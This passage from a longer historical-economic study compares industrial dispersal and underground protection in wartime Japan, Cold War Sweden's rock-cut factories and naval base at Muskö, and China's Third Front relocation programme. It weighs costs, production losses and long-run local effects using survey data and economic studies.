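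The Survey reached a similar conclusion about the aircraft industry. It attributed low airframe output primarily to dispersal, and added that bombs had destroyed many plants before they finished moving. Engine makers were short of special steels, and damage and unfinished underground plants temporarily prevented them from using even the small stocks they had. Removing one obstacle would not have helped for long, because any increase in airframe production would have exhausted Japan's aluminium, and the country was already making too few engines for the airframes it built.

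### Production losses at Japanese military depots

The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Army Air Arsenal and Navy Air Depots* (1947) gives more detailed figures for five military depots that built 3.8 per cent of Japan's aircraft between 1941 and 1945. The depots generally dispersed earlier than private firms did.

The naval depot at Hiro, near Kure, drew up elaborate dispersal plans a year before it started moving in January 1945. It had about 480,000 square feet of dispersed floor space. Three raids between March and July destroyed most of the original site, but by then much of the work had moved elsewhere or underground. The Survey thought dispersal might have reduced the depot's production as much as the bombing did.

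Another naval depot, at Kasumigaura, north-east of Tokyo, mainly repaired aircraft. In 1944 it began moving important equipment to 17 places in the surrounding countryside. It completed only a fifth of this move, with almost no effect on its work. In January 1945 it began moving to two underground sites. By August this second move was 55 per cent complete, and production had dropped by about 20 per cent.

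The Japanese army's air arsenal at Tachikawa began moving its engine production to Kanazawa in August 1944, before any raid in the area. Allied intelligence never discovered the transfer, and the bombers that attacked Tachikawa in 1945 hit a mostly empty site. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey nevertheless judged that the arsenal lost more production through dispersal than through direct attack.

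The depots also lost output for reasons other than bombing and dispersal. Their combined airframe output fell from 138 in December 1943 to 23 in October 1944, largely because they were switching to new types of aircraft and the arsenal had lent workers to the aircraft maker Mitsubishi. Defects in the engine model built at Hiro helped bring down engine output in the second half of 1944. Comparing output before and after the moves would therefore exaggerate the output lost to dispersal.

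### Separating the effects of blockade and bombing

Japan was also under blockade. The Survey estimated that the loss of imports would have cut war production by 40 to 50 per cent from its 1944 peak by August 1945, even if no bomb had fallen on Japanese cities or industry. The Survey wrote in its summary that Japan's economy was largely "being destroyed twice over", so the losses from blockade and bombing cannot simply be added together. A factory that has lost half its steel and half its machines may still produce half as much as before.

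To separate these effects, the Survey's staff compared damaged and undamaged plants with more than 50 workers in 39 cities. By July 1945 the damaged plants were producing 27 per cent of their 1944 peak and the undamaged plants 54 per cent. Together they were producing 35 per cent, which implies that the damaged plants had produced about 70 per cent of the group's peak output.

The staff used the undamaged plants to estimate what output would have been without air attack. By this estimate, bombing reduced output by 19 percentage points (54 minus 35), out of a total fall of 65. They considered this conservative because the raids also hurt undamaged plants by keeping workers away and disrupting supplies. But undamaged plants may also have lost output because they were dispersing, and the comparison cannot measure that loss.

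The same problem affects the German figures. By December 1944 a factory might have been short of coal, power and parts at once. If the coal ran out first, the factory's output would not show how much the shortage of parts would have cut production. The order of events can rule out some causes, but it cannot show exactly how much of the loss each of the others caused.

### Early and late preparation

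Germany's aircraft industry had idle capacity and an industry-wide dispersal plan from 1942, while Japan's had neither. According to Gilbert, German officials estimated that the raids of February 1944 had halved scheduled fighter output for about two and a half months. But single-engine fighter production rose by 30 per cent in March and had trebled by September, because plants added shifts while they repaired and moved. The dispersal plan also helped officials move firms quickly.

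Japan had some idle capacity but lacked the materials and workers to use much of it. Its steelworks could in theory have made 13.6 million tons in 1944, more than twice their actual output, but only with high-grade ore and coking coal from abroad. At the Kasumigaura depot, nine out of ten employees worked the day shift, which must have left many machines little used at night. Running them then would have required more workers and materials, and by July 1945 Japanese industry was losing more than 40 per cent of its working hours to absence, sickness, air-raid alerts and enforced idleness.

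German firms had about fourteen months between the general dispersal order and the end of the war. Japan surrendered less than nine months after the raids from the Marianas began. Even a well-planned move might not have made up for the production lost during it in that time, as Hiro's experience suggests. The two countries also differed in many other ways, so their preparations can't explain everything. Germany could draw on occupied Europe for much of the war, while Japan was losing access to its imports before the heavy raids started.

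Japan's railways and electricity supply were in much better condition than Germany's. The main railway lines still worked reasonably well at the surrender, and trains were running through Hiroshima 48 hours after the atomic bomb. Japan had lost less than a seventh of its generating capacity to air attack, mostly as a side effect of raids on cities. Unlike in Germany, the main lines and power stations were still working when Japanese firms had trouble with dispersal. Local transport worked less well, because damage in the cities delayed both repairs and the movement of machines.

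Small workshops gave little protection in Japanese cities either. Plants with fewer than 250 workers produced half of Tokyo's industrial output. Many stood close together in districts that burned easily, and fire raids destroyed them without targeting them individually. The loss of small suppliers in Tokyo then limited radar and radio production elsewhere.

Japan was far more successful at protecting its military stores. It kept 97 per cent of its guns, shells, explosives and other supplies in dispersed or underground depots, where they were safe from air attack. Unlike a factory, an ammunition depot did not need a steady supply of power, materials and workers.

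## Sweden's rock-hewn plants: engineering records of a programme never bombed

Japanese firms lost production by moving machines into tunnels that were not ready. Sweden, neutral in both world wars, had time to finish its tunnels before using them. Between 1943 and the end of the 1960s, the Swedish state and its suppliers cut workshops, naval docks, aircraft hangars and power stations into hard rock. No enemy attacked them, so the surviving records cover construction, running costs and later use.

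### Why a neutral country dug

After Germany occupied Denmark and Norway in 1940, Swedes feared that they would be bombed or invaded next. After 1945 the danger was the Soviet Union. *Proceedings of the Second Protective Construction Symposium* (O'Sullivan, 1959) collects the papers from a meeting on deep underground building held by RAND, a research institute that worked for the US Air Force. One speaker, Lars de Jounge, explained why Sweden was ahead of other countries in underground building. It lay close to the Iron Curtain, did not want to depend on anyone because it was neutral, and had to import all its oil, gas and coal. Its mining industry also gave it plenty of people who knew how to work in rock.

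De Jounge was an interested party. He worked for Sandvik Steel, and *Stornorrfors power plant*, a history page from the state power company Vattenfall, lists Sandvik among the firms behind "the Swedish method" of rock drilling. He told the meeting that Sweden had put its most important arms production underground when the Second World War started. Two well-documented plants don't support this claim. The aircraft maker Saab finished its underground works only after the war. SKF, in Gothenburg, made ball bearings that Britain valued so highly that civilian pilots fetched them in Mosquito aircraft. The firm dug an underground factory of about 800 square metres but never moved production into it. Subterranea Britannica, a British society that studies underground sites, reports that SKF used the space as an air-raid shelter instead.

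The state paid for much of the programme. Saab planned its works with the Air Force Administration and took charge of construction, while the Administration paid for the plant and owned it. Saab therefore had little more reason to economise than the German firms whose tunnels the Air Ministry had paid for, although Saab had to work in the finished plant.

Sweden also buried much of what its factories depended on. De Jounge listed underground oil and gas stores and hydroelectric stations as well as arms plants. After the war the government searched the west coast for a mountain that could hold a power station with full-sized boilers and stood beside a deep, ice-free harbour. It chose Stenungsund, where blasting started in 1956. Builders removed 1.5 million cubic metres of rock, according to Vattenfall's *The green steel doors of the hidden power plant in Stenungsund, Sweden*. Germany, by contrast,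 had buried mostly aircraft and rocket plants and left its power stations above ground.

### The factories

Saab built its underground plant just over 30 metres below its ordinary factory at Tannefors, in Linköping. Between March 1943 and December 1945, builders blasted out about 146,000 cubic metres of granite to create more than 20,000 square metres (215,000 square feet) of floor space, slightly more than Junkers had in the Tarthun salt mine. If a German firm had started a similar plant on the day of the general dispersal order in February 1944 and also taken 33 months, it would have finished around November 1946.

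About 1,000 people could work at the plant on each shift. It had a sheet-metal shop, an engineering shop and a drop-hammer shop, along with kitchens, canteens, changing rooms and offices. Saab probably assembled its aircraft on the surface, because its list of facilities includes no assembly hall, although De Jounge said that complete aircraft manufacturing had gone underground.

The engine works at Trollhättan and the gun maker Bofors are much harder to assess. The engine firm began with an order for 40 Bristol Mercury engines in 1930. It moved to a new site in 1939 and became Svenska Flygmotor after Volvo bought a majority of the shares in 1941, according to a local history from the municipality, Trollhättans stad. De Jounge said that munitions and explosives plants had also gone underground, but he named no firms and gave no sizes or depths. The argument about factories therefore rests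 mostly on Saab's plant. The navy's base at Muskö is a better example of the engineering of a whole complex.

### The naval base at Muskö

Builders started the base on Muskö, an island south of Stockholm, in 1950 and completed it in 1969. The best description is in *Muskövarvet* (Jansson and Markstedt, 2002), a government inquiry into whether the state could sell the dockyard. The inquiry's only reason to flatter the site was the need to find a buyer.

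The rooms inside the rock cover about 52,000 square metres (560,000 square feet), roughly half the size of the Mittelwerk. The inquiry described five blocks connected by tunnels:

| Block | Contents |
|---|---|
| 1 | Workshops, stores and offices in parallel tunnels, one of them on three levels |
| 2 | A submarine dock 120 metres long, 11 wide and 15 high |
| 3 | Two larger docks, each 150 metres long, 15 wide and 24 high |
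| 4 | Maintenance and storage of missiles, torpedoes and mines |
| 5 | A slipway that can take six ships of 400 tons out of the water |

The planners divided the base into blocks so that if an attack damaged one, the rest could keep working. Each block was supposed to manage its own air in wartime. This layout disperses the base within a single mountain, without long journeys between sites. It does not protect against an attack on something all the blocks share, such as the approach from the sea.

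Sources disagree about how much rock came out of Muskö. Old Salt Blog's *Swedish Navy Returns to Once-Secret Muskö Underground Naval Base* gives 1.5 million tons, while other accounts give 1.5 million cubic metres, which would weigh more than twice as much. The lower figure fits the floor area better. It implies about ten cubic metres of rock per square metre of floor, while the higher figure implies almost 29. The ratio at Saab's plant is seven, and Muskö's very tall docks could explain the difference between seven and ten.

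### Rock, air, heat and power

Strong rock saves money because builders can leave most of it bare. According to figures in the RAND proceedings from Pacific Gas and Electric, an American utility, the company lined only 3 per cent of the length of a tunnel through granite but had to line all of another through shale, volcanic rock and clay. It estimated that excavation cost 25 to 60 per cent more when a tunnel needed supports. Sweden's granite therefore partly explains its success, and a country with poorer rock could not expect the same results.

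Builders who cut a new chamber can also choose its shape. At Muskö, they made the docks to fit the navy's ships, installed overhead cranes in them, and placed supply points for electricity, water, welding gas and compressed air every 15 to 20 metres along the workshop walls.

Swedish designers overcame the damp that had ruined machine tools in some German mines. Saab worried about the air in its plant, so it had fresh air pumped in and set out to make the plant one of the healthiest workplaces in the country. The system could even protect against a gas attack. At Muskö, air enters mainly through the transport tunnels, so the base normally uses electric trucks in them. Its fans can cope with a fire or with ships' engines running in the docks, and heat pumps recover warmth from the outgoing air. American designers of the period generally put a separate building inside each rough chamber. The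 building's roof caught drips and loose stone, and they could run cool air through the gap between its walls and the rock.

Getting rid of heat is more difficult, especially if an attack cuts the plant off from the surface. Bradley Peavy, of the US National Bureau of Standards, reported experiments on the problem in O'Sullivan's proceedings. He put the heat given off inside military underground installations at 4 to 15 million British thermal units an hour, or about 1.2 to 4.4 megawatts. Outside cooling towers and water mains were weak points, so he tested what an installation could do without them.

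His team filled an underground reservoir with 1.5 million gallons of water at 50°F (10°C) and fed in about 1.8 megawatts of heat. After 117 hours, the water had reached about 101°F, slightly above the limit for ordinary air-conditioning plant, and the surrounding rock had absorbed only about 11 per cent of the heat. Such a reservoir could account for 30 per cent or more of a site's excavation. Bare rock did better where the heat load was light. If operators had kept it cool beforehand, it could absorb about 7 watts per square foot of floor for 20 days, enough for offices and dormitories but not for rooms full of machinery.

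Cooling is easier at Muskö because the base is beside the sea. Seawater and heat exchangers provide most of the cooling, supplemented by a conventional cooling plant. The base also has its own waterworks, a deep reserve well, a sewage works and enough backup generation to supply all five blocks. Daimler-Benz's managers had asked for much the same at Goldfisch in 1945. The generators still need fuel, but a state that already stores oil in rock is better placed to provide it.

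Entrances also matter. Saab's workers passed through three air-raid doors and went down by escalator, the longest in Sweden when it opened. An escalator moves people continuously, so it should have avoided the queues that formed at the Tarthun lift. The air force's rock hangar at Säve, near Gothenburg, has a second ramp for aircraft and an emergency staircase, so one blocked exit would not have trapped everything inside.

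American planners reviewed studies of tunnels, bank vaults and Swedish underground installations and predicted that working without windows would not reduce performance. At Saab, special clocks showed the weather outside, but many employees still thought it much nicer to work above ground.

### What it cost to build and run

Direct comparisons between a Swedish rock factory and an equivalent surface plant are scarce. American planners of the 1950s did estimate the difference for three types of installation. In their figures, an ordinary plant on the surface costs 100:

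| | Precision manufacturing plant | Chemical plant | Storage depot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Building in an existing mine | 119 | 134 | 78 |
| Building in newly cut rock | 144 | 160 | 151 |
| Running in an existing mine | 102 | 104 | 98 |
| Running in newly cut rock | 103 | 106 | 99 |

A premium of 44 per cent is far smaller than the cost gap between Messerschmitt's plants at Kematen and Gauting. But that gap exaggerates the premium, because Gauting's wooden huts were far cheaper than a normal factory and Kematen was a rushed job. The American figures probably understate it, because they are estimates for plants that nobody had built and presumably assume good rock and no rush.

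De Jounge gives actual costs for a hydroelectric scheme at Stornorrfors, in northern Sweden, where drilling, blasting and removing the rock from the main water tunnel cost $2.45 per cubic yard, excluding administration. At that price, excavating Saab's plant would have cost about $470,000, or a little over $2 per square foot of floor. The true figure must have been higher, because crews could blast out the 87-foot-high water tunnel in bulk. Still, the estimate fits the accounts from Porta Westfalica, where digging was a small part of the total cost.

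His example of an economical civilian project was a set of underground cisterns for the state wine and spirits monopoly. Wine storage needs far less ventilation, wiring and lighting than an engineering shop, so the example is weak evidence about factories.

The only overall cost figures for Muskö come from Military Review, a military news site, and need official confirmation. It gives a 1950 estimate of 190 million kronor and a final cost of 294 million, an overrun of 55 per cent. Much of the overrun was inflation over 19 years. The site's conversions to 2019 prices imply a real increase of about a fifth.

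Muskö's running costs are better documented, and they cast doubt on the small premiums in the American table. The inquiry found high fixed costs that only a large volume of work could cover. In peacetime the blocks shared air, electricity and water, so the armed forces could not close off the parts they no longer needed and kept incurring interest and depreciation on them. An underground plant may still cost only slightly more to run when it is full.

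### Protection that aged

Muskö's designers meant it to survive a nuclear attack, but nobody could test whether it would. At RAND's meeting, the scientists who studied how shock waves travel through the ground admitted they could not reach definite conclusions, because much of the basic information did not exist. John O'Sullivan, who organised the meeting, said tunnel design still depended largely on intuition and experience. Swedish engineers may have known more, but in 1959 they too had no record of a rock factory surviving a nuclear weapon.

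The air force's hangars show how quickly a design could become outdated. After the first Soviet atomic test, in 1949, Sweden planned 20 hangars in rock and another 20 in concrete. According to *Viggen mountain hangar*, by Aeroseum, the museum now in the Säve hangar, Sweden built only five, all in rock. They gave good protection against bombs of the size used on Hiroshima, 15 to 20 kilotons, but the authorities then judged them inadequate. The Säve hangar, which covers 22,000 square metres and lies nearly 30 metres underground, had taken five years to build and was finished in 1955. SKF's wartime site was also inadequate against the nuclear threat, so the firm dug a second, deeper factory of around 5,000 square metres.

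Herman Kahn, an American nuclear strategist, had warned the RAND meeting about this. He reckoned that a protective building took four or five years from the first statement of requirements to occupation. Most people expected a building to be useful for at least twenty years, which he thought far too much to ask when weapons were changing so fast. He advised planning for a life of at least five or perhaps ten years, whereas Muskö took 19 years just to build.

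We cannot work out whether the programme was worth the money either. It was if the shelters helped deter a Soviet attack. But Sweden would also have stayed at peace if the Soviet Union had never intended to attack, and we cannot tell from the engineering records which was the case.

Defence work had at least one measurable benefit. An American workshop reported in the National Academies' *Panel 3* credited it with giving Scandinavia an underground construction industry. It was not the only cause, since Swedish drilling methods also came from hydroelectric projects that would have gone ahead anyway.

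### Later uses

Saab used its plant as a workshop for about half a century and took over ownership from the state in 1968. After the Cold War it had less need of a protected factory, and around 2000 it began using the space for storage. The plant was useful for so long partly because it lay directly under a working factory and had general-purpose shops, which Saab could use with or without a threat of bombing. The city of Gothenburg owns Säve's hangar, which houses the museum's aircraft.

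When Jansson looked for a buyer for the Muskö dockyard in 2001 and 2002, it had 279 employees and about 300,000 chargeable hours of work a year, nearly all for the navy. Civilian ships could have brought in more work, but the dock entrances in the rock were too low and narrow for all but small ones. The state's fortifications agency concluded that the yard had no market value.

Apart from the shipbuilder Kockums, three companies were interested in the Muskö dockyard, and all of them wanted guaranteed naval orders. Kockums expected to employ no more than 70 people there. The navy had sold a smaller yard at Rindö in 1999 without such a guarantee, partly because the property would have been valuable even if the yard had closed. Jansson and Markstedt recommended that the armed forces keep Muskö, but warned that the cost might eventually force them to give up the dockyard and perhaps the whole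 base.

The navy used the Muskö base until around 2004, by which time a major war in the Baltic seemed unlikely. In 2019 it began moving its command back. Niklas Granholm, an analyst at the Swedish Defence Research Agency, told the Guardian that the decision was based on the assumption that Russia could use powerful weapons against which only Muskö gave enough protection. Sweden could move back because the chambers were still usable. A surface base would not have been available if Sweden had sold the land. Keeping the chambers usable required decades of upkeep on space that the navy did not always need.

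Civil-defence shelters were easier to reuse because they had been designed with peacetime in mind. Time reported in the late 1950s that Sweden had spent some $200 million on civil defence, including a two-storey shelter for 5,500 people in the granite under Västerås. Another large shelter served as a garage. An internet company later chose a rock cavern in central Stockholm for its security and turned it into a data centre called Pionen. The country's defence authorities had originally used the cavern, according to Sweden Underground's *Benefits for building facilities underground*.

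## China's Third Front: economic studies of relocation in peacetime

Like Sweden, China prepared its industry for a war that never came, but on a far larger scale. From 1964 until about 1980, it built railways, steelworks and arms factories in its mountainous interior under a secret programme called the Third Front. Economists have compared places that received these factories with places that did not, so the evidence on long-run effects is better than for the German or Swedish plants.

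### The decision of 1964

In April 1964 the General Staff of the Chinese army reported that most of the country's industry was in fourteen large coastal cities, where air raids or a nuclear strike could destroy it. Mao Zedong read the report and told his planners in May that China needed a rear area in the mountains, according to Covell Meyskens's *Mao's Third Front*, the main history of the programme. China had no nuclear weapons at the time, and it faced two powers that had thousands. The United States had bases from South Korea to the Philippines and was becoming more involved in Vietnam. The Soviet Union, an ally until the two countries split around 1960, had some 200,000 troops on China's northern border.

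Unlike Mao, Deng Xiaoping and the leading planners wanted to put food, clothing and everyday goods first, and they were drafting a five-year plan to do so. They were still repairing the damage from the Great Leap Forward, a forced industrial drive that had ended in a famine that killed some 30 million people. According to Barry Naughton's 1988 China Quarterly article, *The Third Front*, the original plan put 70 per cent of investment on the coast, 20 per cent inland and 10 per cent in between.

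Deng and the others at first agreed only to surveys and a few selected projects. They changed their minds in August, when the United States bombed North Vietnam after the Gulf of Tonkin incident, a reported clash between American and North Vietnamese vessels. By January 1965 Mao had handed the five-year plan to a new committee that was led by the oil minister, Yu Qiuli, and excluded Deng.

Historians disagree about how hard Mao had to push other leaders to accept the Third Front. Naughton wrote in 1988 that national leaders broadly supported the programme. Meyskens, who could use documents published later, argues that Mao exploited international tension to overcome his colleagues' resistance. This account better explains the delay between May and August, although the American bombing evidently frightened the sceptics. If Mao wanted another rapid industrial drive anyway, some of the Third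 Front's cost should be attributed to his economic policy rather than to protecting industry.

### Where the planners put the factories

Mao divided China into three war zones. The First Front was mainly the coast, the Second Front was the belt of provinces behind it, and the Third Front was the interior, where the army and government could retreat if an enemy occupied the rest. Construction began in the south-west, when the Americans in Vietnam seemed the greater danger, and spread to the north-west as fear of the Soviet Union grew.

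Coastal provinces also had to build smaller bases in their own hills. In his 2024 essay *The "Third Front" after Sixty Years*, Barry Naughton reports that Shandong moved 16 machinery factories from its coastal cities into the mountains and sent six larger ones out of the province. At least 100,000 people worked for Shanghai factories in the hills of southern Anhui.

The siting rule was that plants should be close to mountains, dispersed, hidden and, where necessary, in caves. The programme therefore combined relocation, dispersal, concealment and hardening. Planners also wanted access to a railway, because they were in a hurry and heavy equipment was hard to move by road. In *Industrialization from Scratch* (2017), a draft of an economic study they later published, Fan and Zou found that investment within the region did go to rugged places near railways that existed or were under construction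 in 1962. The Sichuan Basin, the region's only large area of fairly flat land, received little industry outside Chengdu and Chongqing.

A Third Front factory in a side valley was hard to find, but it depended on one of a few mountain railways, and the German experience suggests that an enemy could have stopped many plants by cutting those lines. German planners had mostly protected factories that made finished weapons, whereas China also tried to build the supporting industries in the interior. Only about a quarter of the money went to factories for war materials, and much of the rest paid for steel, coal, electricity and transport.

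### The scale of the programme

Between 1964 and 1980, the Third Front took about 40 per cent of the national construction budget, according to Meyskens's *The Third Front Campaign*. Most of the spending came in two waves. The first began in 1964 and broke down in late 1966 because of the Cultural Revolution, Mao's campaign against supposed enemies within the Communist Party. The second began after Chinese and Soviet troops clashed on the border in 1969 and subsided after relations with the United States improved in 1972. The government still spent about a third of the construction budget on finishing existing projects until the late 1970s.

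Figures that Naughton collected for Sichuan, the largest province in the south-west, show how sharply investment rose and fell.

| Period | Sichuan's share of national investment | Sichuan's share of industrial investment |
|---|---|---|
| 1963–65 | 7.5% | 9.1% |
| 1966–70 | 13.3% | 14.6% |
| 1971–75 | 7.9% | 9.8% |

Some of this money would have gone to the interior even without the Third Front. The plan that Mao rejected had set aside 20 per cent of the national construction budget for inland regions. If "inland" meant roughly the area that the Third Front covered, the programme diverted about 20 per cent of the budget, or half of what it spent.

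The total cost in yuan is less certain. Meyskens's book gives 20.5 billion, which is probably ten times too low, possibly because of a misplaced decimal point. In 1982 Naughton read a Chinese economist's complaint that the country had wasted 100 billion on the Third Front, and that waste alone would be about five times Meyskens's total.

About 15 million people took part in the Third Front, most of them from the countryside, and nearly 400 state enterprises moved from coastal cities to the mountains. Many workers expected a factory but arrived at a building site. They slept in tents or in the open and moved heavy machinery by hand. A temporary rural labourer earned about 32 yuan a month and kept about six after his village took its share. That was still good pay for villagers, who typically earned 11 to 15 yuan a year. City workers had more to lose, since they left decent housing and schools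 to live in the mountains indefinitely, often without their families.

The railway from Chengdu to Kunming was among the most dangerous projects. It crosses extremely rugged country, and 2,100 workers died building it. Crews later had to rebuild many sections to correct design errors. Engineers abandoned about a quarter of the original route when they built a modern line.

### The truck factory at Shiyan

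The Second Automobile Works was one of the largest Third Front projects, and its records include an unusually clear account of how planners chose the site. They first picked Xiangxi, in western Hunan, because it was mountainous and near a railway under construction. As planners applied the siting rule more strictly, the search team worried that Xiangxi's valleys were not steep enough. Once the government confirmed that another planned railway would cross the mountains of Hubei, planners moved the project to Shiyan, where the valleys gave better protection from aircraft.

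Workers then spread the plant among several valleys around Shiyan. A truck has thousands of parts, so the managers had to keep moving half-finished goods between sites, as the dispersed German aircraft firms had. China also gave the project some of its best people and machines. The best workers at the First Automobile Works in Changchun, then the country's only real car and truck factory, competed for places at the new plant because they thought it had a better future. Naughton points out that a simple count of workers and machines understates what the Third Front took from the rest of the economy, because the older factories lost their most skilled people.

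He writes that the plant produced very few trucks in the mountains and that the whole enterprise eventually moved to Wuhan. This probably describes the plant's early years better than its whole history. Shiyan still had a large manufacturing workforce in 1985, and two decades later it had far more private manufacturing than similar places that had received no large plant.

### Steelworks and the nuclear plant at Fuling

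Panzhihua, a new steel town in Sichuan, was one of Mao's priorities because it lay beside a large ore deposit. Surveyors had found the ore during the war with Japan, when the Chinese government retreated to the south-west. Connecting the town was a main reason for building the Chengdu–Kunming railway, though the modern line bypasses it.

Two other steelworks were still incomplete some twenty years after the programme began. Both could smelt iron but had hardly any working capacity to turn it into steel. In 1985 Jiuquan, in Gansu, made 620,000 tons of pig iron but only 5,900 tons of steel, according to figures cited by Naughton. Shuicheng, in Guizhou, made 500,000 tons of iron and 35,000 tons of steel. A bearing factory at Hailin had to bring in drinking water by lorry because the local water turned out to be contaminated.

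The 816 plant at Fuling, near Chongqing, is the best-known attempt to put a whole nuclear facility inside a mountain. Workers spent years cutting it into the rock, but the state abandoned it before it was finished. Very little about such projects was public when Naughton wrote his article. He cited a statement by China's nuclear ministry that work on a rear base for the nuclear industry began in 1966 and that the base gradually went into production around 1970. He thought the statement might refer to a site in Hunan or Hubei, so it isn't evidence that the Fuling plant ever operated.

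Like Germany's concrete aircraft bunkers, the plant at Fuling never produced anything. The bunkers' builders ran out of cement, steel and time, but China had years without air raids, so bombing cannot explain why it failed to finish the plant. When construction takes a long time, the government may no longer want the plant by the time it is nearly ready.

### What the programme cost the national economy

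Naughton built his 1988 account from scattered Chinese sources on individual projects. Officials had only recently lifted the ban on mentioning the Third Front when he stayed at Wuhan University in 1982. While there, he copied every reference to it he could find onto index cards, collecting more than a hundred. He concluded that the programme had done more far-reaching damage to China's economic development than the disruption of the Cultural Revolution.

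The losses came partly from plants that never worked properly. In a later essay, Naughton writes that many produced nothing and many others made small, uneconomic batches, more or less by hand. A 1984 State Council report found that only 48 per cent of projects were worth developing further, and the government abandoned the rest. If the abandoned projects had cost as much on average as those it kept, they would have used about a fifth of all national construction spending for sixteen years. The true share may be lower, because the railways and large steelworks were expensive and mostly survived.

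Even a plant that worked could be a loss to the country, because the state could have put the same money into existing industrial cities, where factories already had suppliers, power and transport. Any estimate of the national loss therefore depends on how much the money would have produced there, which nobody can observe.

Politics and haste may also explain some of the Third Front's poor results, so their effects have to be separated from those of location. The Cultural Revolution halted much of the first wave, and some workers blamed hidden "capitalists" in the leadership for their hardships. Managers rushed their projects because they expected war, and the shoddy work took years to repair. A factory left unfinished in 1970 might have done no better on the coast. But Jiuquan was still making almost no steel in 1985, nine years after the Cultural Revolution ended, so political upheaval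 was probably not the only cause.

Other programmes suggest that moving industry inland need not be so wasteful. Naughton notes that the Soviet steelworks at Magnitogorsk, in the Urals, was still the cheapest supplier to the Moscow region in the 1950s, even with transport costs included. It stood in an area that had made iron for centuries. The Soviet Union had about 80 per cent of its military industry in the west when Germany invaded in 1941, and it moved more than a third of this east within about a year.

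China's earlier industrial programme is a closer comparison. In the 1950s the Soviet Union helped it build 149 large plants in 98 counties. Senior generals helped choose the sites, using maps of American and Taiwanese air bases. Heblich, Seror and colleagues (2026), in *Industrial clusters in the long run*, judge that China ran this programme efficiently, "in stark contrast" to the Third Front. Planners of the Soviet-aided plants first looked for places with good access to markets and resources, then considered the danger from bombers. Third Front planners put defence first and often accepted poor industrial sites. The Soviet-aided plants also had better technology and expert help, so location alone does not explain their success. Still, the comparison suggests that taking bombers into account does much less economic harm when planners can choose among places where a factory would do well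 anyway.

The alliance with the Soviet Union had protected some of these places. After the split in 1960, China had to consider Soviet bases as well as American ones, so the area that looked safe from air attack shrank. A factory moved to escape one enemy can therefore become exposed when a neighbour changes sides.

### Lasting growth near the plants

China as a whole probably lost from the Third Front, but many of the places that received factories gained. Fan and Zou studied 73 prefectures (administrative areas of typically about four million people) in the region. They left out provincial capitals and places that were already fairly urban. They measured Third Front investment in each prefecture as the share of its workers employed in large and medium-sized manufacturing plants in 1985. They looked at how many people worked for private manufacturers in 2004, long after the programme had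 ended.

Comparing prefectures that received more investment with those that received less would be misleading if planners had favoured places that were likely to grow anyway. The unusual siting rule reduces this problem. Fan and Zou found that, after accounting for rugged terrain and distance from the railway, a prefecture's earlier development did not predict how much investment it received. Prefectures similar on these measures can therefore reasonably be compared.

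On average, large plants employed 1.1 per cent of a prefecture's workers in 1985. Each additional percentage point was associated with a 1.6-point higher share of employment in private manufacturing in 2004, a large effect given that the average share was 2.7 per cent.

A second method used the date the railway arrived. Because construction was rushed, factories clustered along lines that existed or were being built in 1962, and places that got a railway later received little. Comparing places with similar railway access in 1980 but different access in 1962 gave an effect of 2.1 points. The two estimates are statistically indistinguishable. For each additional point of Third Front employment, private firms were about 10 per cent more productive and manufacturing wages were about 3 per cent higher.

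To check whether the new "private" firms were just old state factories under new owners, Fan and Zou excluded firms with any state ownership and repeated the test on firms founded between 1985 and 1998, before the main wave of privatisation, and on firms with fewer than 25 workers. The effect remained in both groups. The increase came from local people leaving farming for factory work, not from migration between prefectures. Managers and skilled workers probably passed on some of what they knew, and new firms could sell to the large plants or buy from them.

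Fan and Zou also checked their method on Shiyan, which got the truck factory that nearly went to Xiangxi. In 2004 private manufacturers employed 5.6 per cent of workers in Shiyan and 2 per cent in Xiangxi. The figure was 1.4 per cent in an artificial comparison built from a weighted mix of similar prefectures without large plants. Xiangxi's figure was close to this, which suggests that planners did not choose Shiyan over Xiangxi because of some hidden economic advantage. This is only one case, but it supports the method.

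The study's 1985 employment figures measure the factories that existed by then, not the money the state had spent, which is a weakness for anyone weighing the cost of relocation. A prefecture where an expensive project had failed would appear to have received little investment. The estimates therefore describe the benefit of having a surviving plant, which is higher than the average return on everything China tried to build.

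### How local gains fit with a national loss

A made-up example shows why there is no contradiction. Suppose a factory would add 100 units of output on the coast, including its benefit to nearby firms, but only 70 in a mountain valley. If the state builds it in the valley, the people there gain 70, but the country produces 30 less than if the factory were on the coast. A study comparing that valley with a neighboring valley without a factory would find a large benefit but not the national loss.

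Fan and Zou modelled how moving a factory from a more developed region to a less developed one would affect national output. The move could raise output if a new factory brought unusually large benefits to places with little industry. They found no sign of this. The benefit to nearby firms was about the same in the poorer and richer prefectures of the Third Front region, and firms there were much less productive than firms elsewhere. The published version, *Industrialization from scratch* (Fan and Zou, 2021), concludes that the programme reduced regional inequality but probably made the national economy less efficient.

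This conclusion depends on the model, because no one could observe how the same factories would have done on the coast. It also assumes that results from different interior prefectures are a fair guide to the gap between the interior and the coast. But the conclusion fits Naughton's evidence on individual plants, even though the two approaches have little in common.

Some writers place more weight on the local benefits. Chen argues in *Mianyang* that Third Front construction left that Sichuan city with a useful basis for its later growth. A review in War on the Rocks notes that Meyskens, unlike much of the Western literature, does not consider the investment a complete waste. Meyskens credits it with bringing railways, mines and power stations to the interior and narrowing the gap with the coast. These are real benefits, but China could have built the railways and power stations without putting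 factories in narrow valleys.

Local gains also do not necessarily last. Heblich and colleagues followed the counties that received Soviet-aided plants in the 1950s. They matched counties that met the planners' economic criteria and used each county's exposure to American bombers at the time to predict which would get a plant, so that they were not simply comparing successful places with unsuccessful ones. The host counties were 80 per cent more productive than the others by 1982, but 20 per cent less productive by 2010.

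The original plants were still doing well in 2010, but other local firms had come to depend on supplying them or buying from them and had little incentive to innovate. Graduates who might have started businesses there increasingly started them elsewhere. Many Third Front towns also relied on one large employer, so the growth that Fan and Zou measured in 2004 might later have faded in the same way. Heblich and colleagues think the setting may matter, because studies of investment in dispersed or remote places, including Fan and Zou's, have found positive long-term effects. A study of Third Front prefectures in a more recent year could help show whether their growth lasted.

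### The return to the cities

From the late 1970s the government moved investment back to the coast. It had to decide what to do with factories that had lost their military purpose but still held scarce machines and some of the country's best engineers. Officials closed many plants and merged or moved others. By 1985 Chinese newspapers were reporting that enterprises had started to leave "the deep mountains and old forests".

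The military electronics complex in Guizhou, a poor province that now has many data centres, absorbed much of China's very limited expertise in electronics and ran into immense difficulties. When the government opened a special economic zone at Shenzhen, next to Hong Kong, some of the complex's firms set up branches there, which according to Naughton helped to start the city's electronics industry. Other firms moved to the suburbs of Guiyang, the provincial capital. The complex became a company called Zhenhua, which still supplies military electronics.

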